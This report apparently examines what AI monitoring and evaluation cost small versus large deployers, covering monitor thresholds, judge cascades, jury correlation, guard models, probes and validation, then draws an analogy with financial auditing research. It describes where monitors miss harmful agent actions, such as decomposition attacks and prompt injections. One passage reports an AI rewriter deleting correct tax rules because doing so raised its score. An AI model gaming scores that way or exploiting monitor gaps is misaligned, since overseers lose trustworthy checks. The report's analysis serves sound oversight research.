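A team of three people can't spend 200 hours a month on this. If the monitor gives each call a suspicion score, the team can raise the threshold for flagging calls, but the monitor will then miss more harmful ones. The table assumes that the scores of harmless and harmful calls follow two bell curves of equal width. The weaker monitor catches 80% of harmful calls at a 4% false alarm rate, and the stronger one catches 80% at 0.4%.

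| False alarm rate | False alarms a month | Review time | Caught by the weaker monitor | Caught by the stronger monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4,000 | 200 hours | 8.0 of 10 | 9.6 of 10 |
| 0.4% | 400 | 20 hours | 4.8 of 10 | 8.0 of 10 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 5 hours | 3.1 of 10 | 6.6 of 10 |

A large firm with the weaker monitor and 200 hours of staff time catches eight harmful calls. A small firm with the same monitor catches about five with 20 hours and about three with five hours. The small firm therefore misses up to three and a half times as many harmful calls, even though both firms paid the same for the model and could quote the same benchmark score. The risk of missed calls is also hard to see from the AUC, which is about 0.97 for the weaker monitor and 0.99 for the stronger, a difference that looks trivial.

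Real scores are not spread as smoothly as a bell curve, because prompted models tend to give many harmless transcripts the same high score. There may therefore be no threshold that produces the number of alarms the team can handle. Pramod and colleagues ran Gemma 4 with three prompts on both kinds of misuse, and in five of the six combinations the only way to get false alarms down to 2% was to flag nothing. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave whole-number scores. On decomposition attacks, a threshold of 9 flagged about 14% of harmless transcripts, while a threshold of 10 flagged none but caught only 55% of the harmful ones. Averaging several verdicts on each action gives finer scores, but the deployer pays for each verdict.

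The team could instead keep the threshold low and read the alarms faster. Caldwell and colleagues warn, without giving figures, that people who have to approve an agent's calls one by one soon accept them without understanding them. A reviewer who meets one real problem in 500 alarms could easily do the same, and would then miss problems that the monitor had flagged. The shop could also have a stronger model recheck the alarms, or let the monitor block calls with no human review. Blocking takes no staff time, but at a 4% false alarm rate the monitor would stop about 4,000 legitimate actions a month, many of them refunds and address changes that customers were entitled to.

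## Can a cheap evaluator be made as good as an expensive one?

A cheap evaluator can sometimes match an expensive one, but mainly for deployers who can afford to check. It does better when it doesn't judge cases it is unsure about, or when it is given the right answers in advance. A small model trained for the specific task can also do well. Having several cheap evaluators vote hardly helps. Nearly every method that works needs labels from skilled people, and those labels cost about as much for a firm with a thousand customers as for one with ten million.

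### Passing on the hard cases

In a *cascade*, a cheap model judges every case first and passes the uncertain ones to a more expensive model. The difficulty is deciding how sure the cheap model has to be. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, set this threshold with human labels. Suppose the shop wants a judge to pick the better of two replies and will tolerate disagreement with its staff on 15% of verdicts. The method would work as follows:

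1. Staff members pick the better reply in about 500 pairs.
2. The cheap judge picks too, with a confidence score for each choice.
3. A program starts with a very strict confidence threshold and counts how often the judge and the staff disagree on the pairs above it. From that count it calculates an upper bound on the true disagreement rate, with at most a 10% risk that the bound is too low.
4. The program lowers the threshold step by step and stops at the last point where the bound is still below 15%.

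Pairs below the threshold go to a stronger judge, which has its own threshold. If no judge is confident enough, the pair gets no verdict. In symbols, the guarantee is

P(judge agrees with human | confidence ≥ threshold) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the tolerated disagreement. It holds for at least 90% of the label samples that the shop might have drawn.

With fewer labels, the same observed disagreement rate gives a higher upper bound. If 200 pairs lie above a threshold and the judge disagrees with the staff on 20 of them, the observed rate is 10%, the bound is about 13%, and the threshold passes. If only 50 pairs lie above it and the judge disagrees on 5, the observed rate is still 10%, but the bound is about 18% and the threshold fails. A firm with fewer labels therefore has to escalate more cases or leave more undecided.

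The method also needs an accurate confidence score, and judges' scores tend to be too high. Jung and colleagues prompt the judge several times, each time with a few examples of one person's preferences, and average the answers. On a set of chatbot replies, this cut the average gap between stated confidence and actual agreement from 37 to 7.5 percentage points for Mistral-7B, a small open model.

Their cascade ran from Mistral-7B through GPT-3.5 to GPT-4:

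| Task | Target agreement | Share of cases decided | Share of verdicts from GPT-4 | Trials that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 90% | 55.7% | 43.5% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot replies | 85% | 63.2% | 17.5% | 91.0% |

GPT-4 alone agreed with people on about 78% of the chatbot pairs, so the cascade's verdicts were more reliable than those of its most expensive member. But the cascade reached that reliability by leaving more than a third of the pairs undecided. People disagreed with one another more on those pairs than on the others, so a deployer would also find them the hardest to settle by hand.

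The savings depend on the target. With a target of 85%, the cheapest version of the cascade cost 65.5% as much as running GPT-4 on every case and decided 60.9% of cases, so each verdict cost slightly more than one from GPT-4. With a target of 80%, it decided 77.6% of cases for 21.5% of the cost of GPT-4. A version without GPT-4 decided 68.3% of cases for 12.6% of that cost. These figures count only the fees for OpenAI's models. Prompting the judge five times instead of once more than quadrupled those fees and raised the share of cases decided by two percentage points.

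A guarantee of agreement is also weaker when bad outputs are rare. If 95% of the shop's transcripts are good, a judge that approves everything would meet a 90% agreement target. Jung and colleagues tested choices between two replies, where a judge can't approve everything. To limit how many harmful transcripts the judge approves, the shop would have to run the procedure on harmful cases alone, and it would need hundreds of labelled ones.

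A later paper, *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), found another limit. When judges picked the best of 5, 10 or 20 replies, their confidence predicted human agreement less well as the number of replies grew. The paper's solution is to draw up a shortlist that very probably contains the reply people prefer, then pick from it or abstain. The two guarantees multiply, so 90% for the shortlist and 90% for the pick give 81% overall.

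*Conformal Cascade* (2026) offers a guarantee for language model cascades in general, but the guarantee weakens with each model added. With two models and a 5% error allowance, the cascade keeps the right answer at least 90% of the time. This method needs labelled examples too. C3PO, a rival method, needs none, but it guarantees only that the cascade stays within budget, not that its answers are right.

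### When the second judge makes the same mistakes

The newest test of cascades found large savings and almost no gain in accuracy. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two *decision models*, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text, with three fast, lower-priced language models. The decision models were TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider. Decider costs $0.02 per million input tokens, a fifth of the list price of the cheapest general models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The comparison used nine sets of human judgments on material including chemistry answers, student essays and chatbot replies.

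The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models, but each decision model was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. The samples were often too small to tell whether the other comparisons were ties. Still, a buyer would struggle to justify paying 300 times as much on this evidence.

Both decision models look like good first stages for a cascade, because on most of the nine sets they were less confident when they were wrong. A cascade matched the best language model at less than half the cost on seven sets with Jev first and on six with the Decider first. But even when Rao and Callison-Burch chose the thresholds with hindsight, no cascade that fell back on the cheaper language models beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points.

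A little bookkeeping explains why. When the cheap judge passes a case on, the cascade's answer is the expensive judge's answer. The two can differ only on the cases the cheap judge keeps:

cascade's gain over the expensive judge = share of cases kept where only the cheap judge is right − share kept where only the expensive judge is right

If both judges make the same mistakes, the first share is close to zero, and no threshold can change that. On Jev's most confident errors, 96% of the three language models' verdicts gave the same wrong answer as Jev. If the errors were independent, the figure would have been about 50%. More expensive models from the same three companies had similar results. Some of these shared errors may come from disputable labels, since the human raters had often disagreed on those cases.

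A first stage that works from different information might do better. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads the numbers a language model has already computed while processing text, so it costs almost nothing to run. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) used a probe to detect requests for help with cyberattacks and sent a request to Gemini 2.5 Flash only when the probe's result was uncertain. This combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, but the error bars are wide, so it is safer to conclude that it matched Flash than that it beat it. On a set of requests that another model had rewritten to hide their purpose, the probe alone missed 42%, while Flash missed 21%.

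*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger advantage. Its probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in AI agents' work, while a monitor that used Kimi K3 to read the text caught 72.7%. Both were set to flag at most 5% of a set of harmless sessions. The probe was trained on over a million labelled passages, a cost that a provider can spread over all its customers. The shop couldn't use the method even if it had the labels, because it rents its agent and has no access to the model's internal numbers. A clinic that hosts an open model has that access, but it would need to find the labels and someone who can train a probe.

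### Why a jury of cheap judges adds so little

In practice, the votes of several cheap judges are far from independent, which limits how much a majority vote can improve on a single judge. If the votes were independent and each was right with probability p, a majority of three would be right with probability 3p² − 2p³. For judges that are each right 70% of the time, that is 78.4%, and a majority of five would be right 83.7% of the time.

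Yang and colleagues model this by letting the difficulty of the cases vary. On any one case, each vote is right with probability q. An easy case has a q near 1, and a case that reliably misleads this kind of judge has a q near 0. Across cases, q follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1:

q ~ Beta(ps, (1 − p)s), with s = 1/ρ − 1

The average of q is p, the accuracy of a single vote. The variance of q is p(1 − p)/(s + 1), which equals ρp(1 − p), so ρ is the correlation between two votes on the same case. At ρ = 0, every case is equally hard and the votes are independent. At ρ = 1, q is always 0 or 1, so the jurors are either all correct or all wrong on each case and extra votes add nothing.

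Averaging 3q² − 2q³ over this distribution gives the accuracy of a three-vote jury:

accuracy = p + p(1 − p)(2p − 1) × (1 − ρ)² ÷ (1 + ρ)

The term after the plus sign is the jury's gain, and correlation shrinks it quickly because (1 − ρ) is squared. The table shows the result for p = 70%.

| Correlation between votes | One vote | Three votes | Five votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 78.4% | 83.7% |
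| 0.3 | 70.0% | 73.2% | 74.4% |
| 0.7 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 70.6% |
| 0.95 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |

On LLMBar, a set of pairs designed to mislead, Yang and colleagues measured correlations of 0.944 to 0.972 between repeated samples from the same Qwen3 judge, and 0.664 to 0.706 for the MiniMax judges. Qwen3-1.7B scored 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, so five times the cost produced about eight more correct answers out of 419. The statistical model that allows for correlation typically predicted a jury's accuracy on LLMBar to within a percentage point, while predictions that assumed independence were off by about eight points.

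The formula also implies that when a judge is so weak that p is below one half, independent votes would make the jury worse than a single juror. The Qwen3-1.7B jury avoided this loss only because its votes were so alike.

Mixing different models should reduce the correlation, and Laddha and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Verga and colleagues in which a varied panel of small judges beat a single large one. More recent evidence is less favourable. Yang and colleagues' mixed juries also did worse than independence would predict. When Laddha and colleagues formed juries of three from their five best small judges, accuracy rose by only 0.06%. Rao and Callison-Burch found no setup in which the median of several judges' verdicts reliably beat the most accurate single judge.

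Debate between judges doesn't clearly help either. Laddha and colleagues found that debate among small judges lowered accuracy in every configuration they tried. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-4B and GLM-5.1 scored 89.7% on LLMBar after debating, but GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0%, so a deployer already paying for GLM-5.1 could skip the debate and use its verdict. Asking a model to review its own verdict works even worse. Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tried this with six models in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*. Accuracy fell for nearly every combination of model and prompt, with the biggest drops for two of the small models.

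### Small models trained for one job

Specialised training can close much of the gap if the deployer's task resembles the training task. For example, OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard by fine-tuning its open model gpt-oss with reinforcement learning to label content under policies, according to *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026). In *CourtGuard* (2026), the 20-billion-parameter safeguard model was right on 91.9% of 850 test items, compared with 73.4% for the ordinary gpt-oss model of the same size.

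The same test suggests that a better procedure can replace the special training, though *CourtGuard*'s developers have an interest in that conclusion. The ordinary model reached 91.8% accuracy when *CourtGuard*'s method made it work through the written policy step by step. Simply letting it reason raised accuracy to 78.8%, and having several copies vote gave 78.1%. Running the specialised model once is probably cheaper than running a longer procedure on every item, but a firm that already uses an ordinary model could get most of the benefit without switching.

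Size makes little difference among these safety models. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen3Guard in versions of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), from the developers of a rival guard model, compares the smallest version with gpt-oss-safeguard on multilingual safety tests, using F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

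| Model | Checking users' prompts | Checking the model's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, strict setting | 79.3 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, loose setting | 61.0 | 78.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 78.6 | 79.8 |

The smaller model does about as well as the larger one with about 1/33 as many parameters. For prompts, choosing the strict or loose setting makes an 18-point difference, far more than the difference between the two models. A deployer that left Qwen3Guard on the wrong setting would lose most of the benefit of its special training, and would need its own labelled examples to notice.

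Outside their training task, these specialised models can be worse than a general model of similar size. Biskupski and Kleber compared five of them with Qwen2.5 7B, a small general model, and all five had lower average scores. The test used 416 labelled items about harmful or unwanted content. Prometheus 2, which was trained for grading, also judged 118 items on similarity and truthfulness that the other four could not. Google's two ShieldGemma models, one with 27 billion parameters, did about as well as random guessing, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 had trouble with content that could damage a brand. IBM's Granite 3 Guardian beat Qwen in four of the six categories it was designed for. Each category had between 34 and 113 items and one person labelled them all, so the ranking of the guard models is uncertain. But the overall result fits Pramod and colleagues' finding that guard models did poorly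 on prompt injections, which their categories don't cover.

Models specialised for grading are similarly uneven. Perplexity made the Decider by fine-tuning a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on 626,033 examples. On a set of essays by language learners, its better mode gave the same score as the human raters 51.0% of the time, compared with 51.4% for an individual rater and 29.8% for the best of the three language models. On whole dialogues, its better score was 41.1%, compared with 56.9% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

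The Decider also beat all three language models on HelpSteer2, a set of ratings of assistants' replies. But its training data included HelpSteer2 labels, so that result may be a poor guide to how it would do on a deployer's own replies. Even with that advantage, its 63.1% was only about three points better than always giving the most common scores. A grader would have no such advantage on the shop's replies unless the shop trained it itself, which would probably take at least the 2,000 or so labelled comparisons that Gao and colleagues' reward models needed.

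### Giving the judge more to work with

A cheap judge does much better when it only has to compare an output with a correct answer, as the small Qwen3 judges showed. Supplying those answers takes less work when questions repeat often. If half the shop's customers ask one of 200 questions, an employee can write 200 model answers in a week or two, and a cheap judge can use them as long as the policies stay the same. A law office that answers a new question every time would have to do the whole job by hand before the judge could check it. A stronger AI model could write the reference answers, but the judge would then reproduce that model's mistakes.

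Having a judge write its reasons before its score is cheaper still. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, tried to improve a judge that rated code quality from 1 to 5. Four rounds of rewriting the instructions did not help. Putting the reasons first then raised exact agreement with the reference scores from 42.6% to 51.9%, or from 23 to 28 of 54 code directories. The gain may be partly luck, since the judge had matched 25 with the original instructions. But the change costs only the tokens for an explanation that many deployers want anyway.

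A deployer can also leave the judge as it is and correct its results. This requires two error rates, which a modest number of human labels can provide. If θ is the true share of bad outputs, then

share the judge rejects = θ × (share of bad outputs it rejects) + (1 − θ) × (share of good outputs it rejects)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (share the judge rejects − share of good outputs it rejects) ÷ (share of bad outputs it rejects − share of good outputs it rejects)

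In the example from the first section, an employee labelled 200 transcripts, and the judge rejected 20 of the 40 bad ones (50%) and 10 of the 160 good ones (6.25%). Suppose the judge rejects 12% of next month's 10,000 transcripts. The shop can estimate that about 13% of them are bad, since (0.12 − 0.0625) ÷ (0.50 − 0.0625) ≈ 0.13.

The estimate's accuracy is limited by the labels behind it. With 40 bad transcripts, the 50% figure has a sampling error of about eight percentage points, which alone moves the estimate between 11% and 16%. The formula also becomes less reliable as the judge gets worse. If the judge rejects good and bad outputs equally often, the denominator is zero, and no correction can work because the judge's verdicts contain no information about quality.

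Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, and restrict the error rates to the range that the labelled cases make plausible. This reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with simpler methods. Also estimating the rates separately for cases where the judge was more and less confident reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when labels were scarcest, as they usually are for a small deployer.

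All of this corrects only an average, so the shop would know that about 1,300 of its 10,000 transcripts are bad, but not which ones the judge had missed. It could use that estimate to compare two versions of an agent or to decide whether to stop using one, but a monitor couldn't use it to decide whether to let a particular refund through.

### The cost of knowing that it works

Any of these remedies can fail without anyone noticing, so the deployer has to test the result on its own task. Wahi's results show how easily such a test can mislead. After tuning on 15 directories of code, the judge matched the reference scores exactly on 80% of them. With the same instructions, it matched on 51.9% of the full set of 54. If it still matched on the same 12 of the first 15, it matched on only 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

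Overfitting to the tuning set probably explains part of the drop. Senior engineers scored the first 15 directories, but an AI model tuned to imitate them scored the other 39, so some of the lost agreement may be that model's error. The small sample may also have contributed, because even without any tuning, 12 correct out of 15 would be compatible with a true rate from about 52% to 96%. A small firm whose judge scored 80% on 15 examples could easily believe the judge was good.

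Testing an evaluator takes skill as well as labels. In one of Wahi's systems, which checked contracts, a faulty program recorded some clauses as compliant when the reviewer's written comments described them as violations. A second AI model that was rewriting the agent's instructions then removed correct rules about tax clauses, because removing them improved the score. In another case, a broken set of instructions made the judge's answers unreadable. The test program replaced each missing score with a 3, which happened to be closer to the experts' average than the judge's real scores had been, so the broken version won. Someone has to read the individual cases to catch such mistakes, and a three-person company may have nobody who knows how to do this.

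Monitors are harder to validate than judges because harmful actions are rare. If 10 of the shop's 100,000 monthly tool calls are harmful, a random sample would need about 500,000 calls to contain 50 harmful ones. Labelling them at three minutes each would take 25,000 hours. In practice, a deployer has to write or simulate harmful cases, which takes more expertise than labelling and leaves some doubt about whether they resemble real ones.

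Suppose that labels, tests and an engineer's time cost $50,000 in total. This total hardly depends on how many checks the evaluator makes, since 500 labels are about as informative about 100 million cases as about 100,000. The setup cost per check therefore falls as the number of checks rises. The table combines this cost per check with the token prices from the first section, for checks that each read 8,000 tokens and write 200.

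| Cost per check | 100,000 checks | 100 million checks |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | $0.50 | $0.0005 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, tokens only | $0.0009 | $0.0009 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, with validation | $0.5009 | $0.0014 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, tokens only | $0.072 | $0.072 |

Both deployers can rent the same models at the same list price, but validation costs the small deployer a thousand times as much per check. For the large deployer, a validated cheap evaluator costs 140,000 dollars in total and the expensive model costs 7.2 million, so it has a strong financial reason to pay for the labels. The small deployer would pay 50,090 dollars for the validated cheap model and 7,200 for the expensive one untested. Its cheapest option is to use the cheap model untested, for 90 dollars.

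At these prices, validating the cheap model pays for itself after about 700,000 checks, or seven months of the shop's traffic, if the provider doesn't replace the model in that time. If it does, the shop has to rerun its tests and may need new labels. A deployer with 100 million checks, however, could pay the full 50,000 dollars every month with little effect on its budget.

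## What does the economics of auditing say about who gets good oversight?

A small deployer with an untested monitor, like an investor reading a company's audited accounts, relies on a check whose quality it can't see. Economists have studied this problem in financial auditing for more than forty years. Their work suggests that good oversight goes mainly to organisations that have to convince outsiders, and that who chooses and pays the checker can matter as much as the checker's skill. Large auditors probably do better work than small ones, though researchers dispute how much of the difference comes from their clients. Only part of this applies to AI evaluators, because a corner shop and a bank can rent the same model.

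### The audit that investors can't see

A company's managers know whether its accounts are honest, but the people who might lend it money or buy its shares do not. Investors who can't tell honest accounts from inflated ones will pay less for any company's shares, including an honest one's. In an audit, which addresses this problem, an outside accountant examines the books and gives an opinion on whether the accounts are fair.

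Investors don't see the auditor's work, and a careful audit usually ends in the same short letter as a careless one. In a sample of 6,747 American companies with large auditors, only 3.8% had received a going-concern report, a warning of substantial doubt that the company would survive another year (Reynolds and Francis, 2000, *Does Size Matter?*). An investor therefore learns little from a clean letter about how careful the audit was.

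DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined audit quality as the market's estimate of the probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, list this among the two most cited definitions. As a formula,

audit quality = chance of discovering a breach × chance of reporting it once discovered

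Suppose one auditor discovers 90% of breaches but reports only half of those, while another discovers 60% and reports 90% of those. The second auditor is less skilled but better by this measure, because it reports 54% of all breaches and the first reports 45%.

In *The State of Audit Quality*, Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) instead take an "accuracy-centric" view, judging audit quality by whether the audited accounts were right. This is easier to check afterwards, but an auditor who did nothing and happened to have honest clients would still get credit.

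### Why a large auditor might be harder to lean on

The company under audit usually hires the auditor, pays it and can replace it. DeAngelo argued that an auditor with many clients can better resist the pressure this creates. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, explain the reasoning:

1. The first audit of a new client costs more than later ones, because the auditor has to learn the business.
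2. A rival would have to learn it too, so the auditor already in place can later charge more than its own costs.
3. Firms bidding for a new client know this and offer the first audit below cost, expecting to recover the loss later.
4. If the client then leaves early, the auditor loses those later profits, which gives the client a way to threaten it.
5. An auditor caught hiding a breach for one client may also lose its profits on all the others.

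For example, suppose the first audit costs the auditor $100,000 and the auditor can make a $10,000 profit in each of the next five years. Competition would push the opening bid down to about $50,000, ignoring interest. If the client left after the first audit, the winner would lose $50,000 in future profits.

Now suppose the auditor finds a breach, the client threatens to leave, and a cover-up would have a 5% chance of being exposed and driving away every other client. An auditor with 10 such clients would keep $50,000 by hiding the breach, at an expected cost of $22,500 (0.05 × 9 × $50,000), so the cover-up is profitable. For an auditor with 500 clients, the expected cost is about $1.25 million. DeAngelo treated the profits on other clients as a "collateral bond" that the auditor stands to lose if it cheats.

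Simunic and Stein doubted this argument because it requires auditors' costs to fall substantially after the first year, which nobody had shown. They also found it unclear why a larger bond would make an auditor discover more. The threat of exposure gives an auditor a reason to report what it finds, but not a reason to look, since an auditor that hasn't looked has no findings to conceal.

In a 1993 paper, *Auditing Standards, Legal Liability, and Auditor Wealth*, Ronald Dye explained how the threat of a lawsuit can give auditors a reason to be careful. Investors can sue an auditor over a careless audit, but they can't collect more than the auditor owns. Suppose that skipping some tests saves $20,000 and adds one percentage point to the chance of a $10 million judgment. An auditor worth $50 million would expect to lose $100,000 by skipping them, so it does the tests. An auditor worth $200,000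 would expect to lose only $2,000, so it skips them. The auditor's wealth therefore works as a bond for careful work, and investors may also value a wealthy auditor simply because it could compensate them.

Reynolds and Francis tested whether dependence on a client makes auditors lenient. At each of the biggest audit firms, even the largest client accounted for less than 0.2% of the firm's audited sales. But local offices sign the audit reports, and the average client made up about 8% of its office's total. If fees made auditors lenient, these offices should have been more lenient with their largest clients.

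Reynolds and Francis found the opposite. Among 2,439 companies with losses or negative cash flow, those that were large relative to their auditor's office were more likely to receive a going-concern report, controlling for their financial condition. In the wider sample, auditors also gave such clients less freedom to adjust their reported profits. Reynolds and Francis attribute this to the lawsuits and bad publicity that follow when a prominent client fails. If they are right, auditors were strictest with the clients whose failure would have hurt the audit firm most, and less strict with the same firm's small clients.

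### What a better auditor costs, and who buys one

If large auditors did better work, we would expect them to charge more. In 1980, Simunic tested whether they did charge more, using 397 audits of American companies with assets from $500,000 to about $10 billion. According to Simunic and Stein, the eight largest audit firms charged no more than the others, and perhaps slightly less.

A 1984 Australian study by Francis found that the large firms did charge more, but its companies were about a tenth the size of Simunic's. A follow-up with Stokes found most of the premium among the smallest companies, whose assets averaged 1.8 million Australian dollars. Francis and Stokes suggested that large auditors save enough on big clients to offset the extra cost of quality, but not on tiny ones. If so, only small companies pay extra for a well-known auditor.

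This evidence is weaker than it looks because researchers observe only the total fee, which is the price per unit of work multiplied by the amount of work. A large auditor that bills more may charge a higher price for the same work, or it may do more work.

In the early 1980s, Dopuch and Simunic argued that managers buy an audit partly to control their own organisation and partly to be believed by outsiders. Outsiders can't inspect the audit work, so they judge it by something they can observe, usually the auditor's name. Simunic and Stein note that companies often replace a satisfactory local accountant with a national firm when they first sell shares to the public. The accounts may be no riskier than the year before, but the company now has to convince investors who don't know it.

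The audit market supplies oversight where someone with money demands it, which isn't necessarily where a failure would do the most harm. A family business with no outside investors has little reason to pay for a famous auditor, and many countries exempt small companies from audits. The business's customers and neighbours may have a lot to lose if it hides a problem, but they don't choose the auditor and can't reward the owner for choosing a better one.

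### Inspection results by size of firm

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US regulator of auditors, directly inspects a selection of each firm's audits. It counts those with a serious deficiency, meaning the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The table combines results from the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) with the 2025 results for the six largest firms, reported in Ho and Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026). The Big Four are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC.

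| Audit firms | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Other US firms with more than 100 public clients | 53% | 52% | – |
| Unaffiliated firms with 100 or fewer | 67% | 61% | – |
| Non-US members of global networks with 100 or fewer | 35% | 26% | – |

The 2024 figures in the last three rows are PCAOB estimates made before its reports were final. They are consistent with Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025), which put the final average for eight mid-sized firms at about half.

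In 2024, inspected audits by small firms were about three times as likely as those by larger firms to be seriously deficient. Investors in the small firms' clients didn't necessarily face three times the risk, because the inspected audits weren't typical. The PCAOB chooses many audits because they look risky, and its *Inspection Data for U.S. Global Network Firms* warns that the selection doesn't represent a firm's work as a whole and that results may not be comparable between firms. Small audit firms may also have more clients with disorderly books, which are harder to audit well.

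The firms in the bottom row audit few companies listed in the US but do about as well as the six largest US firms did that year (26%), which complicates any simple rule about size. Many are large in their own countries, and all share a network's name and methods. Their results fit DeAngelo's argument if the bond belongs to the network, since a scandal at one member can drive clients away from the others.

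A deficiency also doesn't mean the accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) counts one restatement, a formal correction of published accounts, among the 312 audits the PCAOB reviewed at the six largest firms in 2025. The Center represents the audit industry and has an interest in making this point, but the distinction is real. The deficiency rate measures whether auditors did enough work to discover a breach, and is much weaker evidence of whether they would have reported one.

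The Big Four's drop in 2025 raises the question of who checks the inspector. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) estimates a 1 in 14,000 chance that the drop was random. The earlier trend pointed to a rate of 14% to 17%. The post notes that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget. It suggests that the board or the Commission removed findings that the inspectors had proposed, but acknowledges that this is speculation about a confidential process. EY attributes its own drop from 28% to 5% to a billion-dollar investment in technology and staff.

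Even if the regulator did go easier on the largest firms in 2025, that can't explain the gap between them and the next two, which existed well before the change of leadership. At Grant Thornton and BDO combined, 70% of audits were deficient in 2023 and 54% in 2024, compared with 26% and 20% at the Big Four. The 2025 figures are still a poor guide to the size of the gap.

Research on local offices supports the same conclusion. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2010), in *Audit Office Size, Audit Quality, and Audit Pricing*, studied American companies from 2000 to 2005 and found that larger offices did better audits and charged more, even after controlling for the size of the whole firm. Francis, Mehta and Zhao (2015) cite evidence that larger offices are also more likely to issue going-concern reports. Hiring a well-known firm therefore doesn't guarantee a client the same quality of audit in every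 city.

### Better auditors or better clients?

Large auditors tend to have large, well-run clients, whose accounts might be good no matter who audited them. In 2011, Lawrence, Minutti-Meza and Zhang argued that this explains most of the Big Four firms' apparent advantage. They used *propensity score matching*, which uses a company's size and other characteristics to estimate how likely it is to hire a Big Four firm, then compares companies that were about equally likely to hire one but made different choices.

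They compared three signs of quality:

- how much of a company's profit rested on unexplained accounting adjustments
- how high a return investors demanded for holding its shares
- how accurately analysts forecast its earnings

Before matching, Big Four clients did significantly better on all three. After matching, none of the differences was statistically significant.

DeFond, Erkens and Zhang (2017), in *Do Client Characteristics Really Drive the Big N Audit Quality Effect?*, replied that the result depended on how researchers did the matching, including which characteristics they used, how close a match had to be and how many companies they paired with each Big Four client. DeFond and colleagues tried random combinations of these choices, kept those that produced comparable groups and applied four common measures of audit quality. Most combinations showed an advantage for large auditors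 on most of the measures. Lawrence, Minutti-Meza and colleagues answered the critique in *Comment and Response*, and DeFond and colleagues responded in turn.

Cready (2020), in *The “Big N” Audit Quality Kerfuffle*, points out a more basic problem, which is that a statistically insignificant result may mean there is no difference or only that the data are too noisy to show one. Even before matching, the data were compatible with a saving in investors' required return of anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.71 percentage points, around an estimate of 0.37. For a company worth a billion dollars, that range is $300,000 to $7.1 million a year. After matching, the ranges generally still included meaningful advantages for large auditors, so Cready concludes that the 2011 study gives little reason to think matching removed the effect.

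Matching on visible characteristics can't account for invisible ones, such as how honest the managers are. Researchers use *two-sided matching* models to try to infer these from which auditors and clients pair up, since each side chooses the other. *Two-Sided Matching in the Audit Market* (2025) found that the advantage of Big Four auditors in avoiding serious restatements weakened or disappeared once the model accounted for these invisible characteristics. But *A two-sided matching model of the audit market for IPO firms* (Li, McNichols and Raghunandan, 2018) used a similar model for newly listed companies and found that Big Four clients were still significantly less likely to restate their accounts.

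The most persuasive evidence comes from companies that got a different auditor without choosing one. In *Big N Auditors and Audit Quality*, Jiang, Wang and Wang (2019) identified 331 companies that became clients of a large audit firm because it bought their existing auditor. Their audits improved compared with those of similar companies. Clients could still leave after a takeover, so those that stayed may have been the ones willing to accept a stricter auditor, but this is a smaller problem than if the companies had chosen the large firm themselves.

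*How Big-4 Firms Improve Audit Quality* follows audit partners who kept the same private-company client when they moved to a Big Four firm. Audit quality rose after the move, which the study attributes to learning and to stronger incentives and monitoring. The Big Four also recruited partners who were already better than their colleagues. So large auditors probably do have an advantage, though a smaller one than the raw inspection rates suggest, and part of it comes from the firm rather than the individual auditor.

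### When paying more buys a better audit

A client can pay an unusually high fee because its auditor is expensive or because its own audit is. Moon, Shipman and colleagues (2019), in *Do Clients Get What They Pay For?*, separated these two reasons. They predicted each company's fee from its characteristics and split the difference from the actual fee into two parts:

actual fee = predicted fee + what the auditor charges above prediction everywhere + what remains for this client

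Suppose a company's predicted audit fee is $1 million and it pays $1.25 million. If its auditor charges about 15% more than predicted across all its clients, then about $150,000 of the excess is an auditor premium and the other $100,000 is specific to this client.

Only the auditor premium was associated with better audits. When it rose by one standard deviation, the likelihood of a material misstatement fell by 16% to 26% relative to the average rate. A higher client-specific premium was not associated with better audits, and in some versions of the analysis it was associated with more misstatements. Moon and colleagues suggest that this part of the fee reflects hidden risks, extra work and the client's bargaining skill. A company with chaotic records may pay more because its auditor needs longer to reach the same level of confidence.

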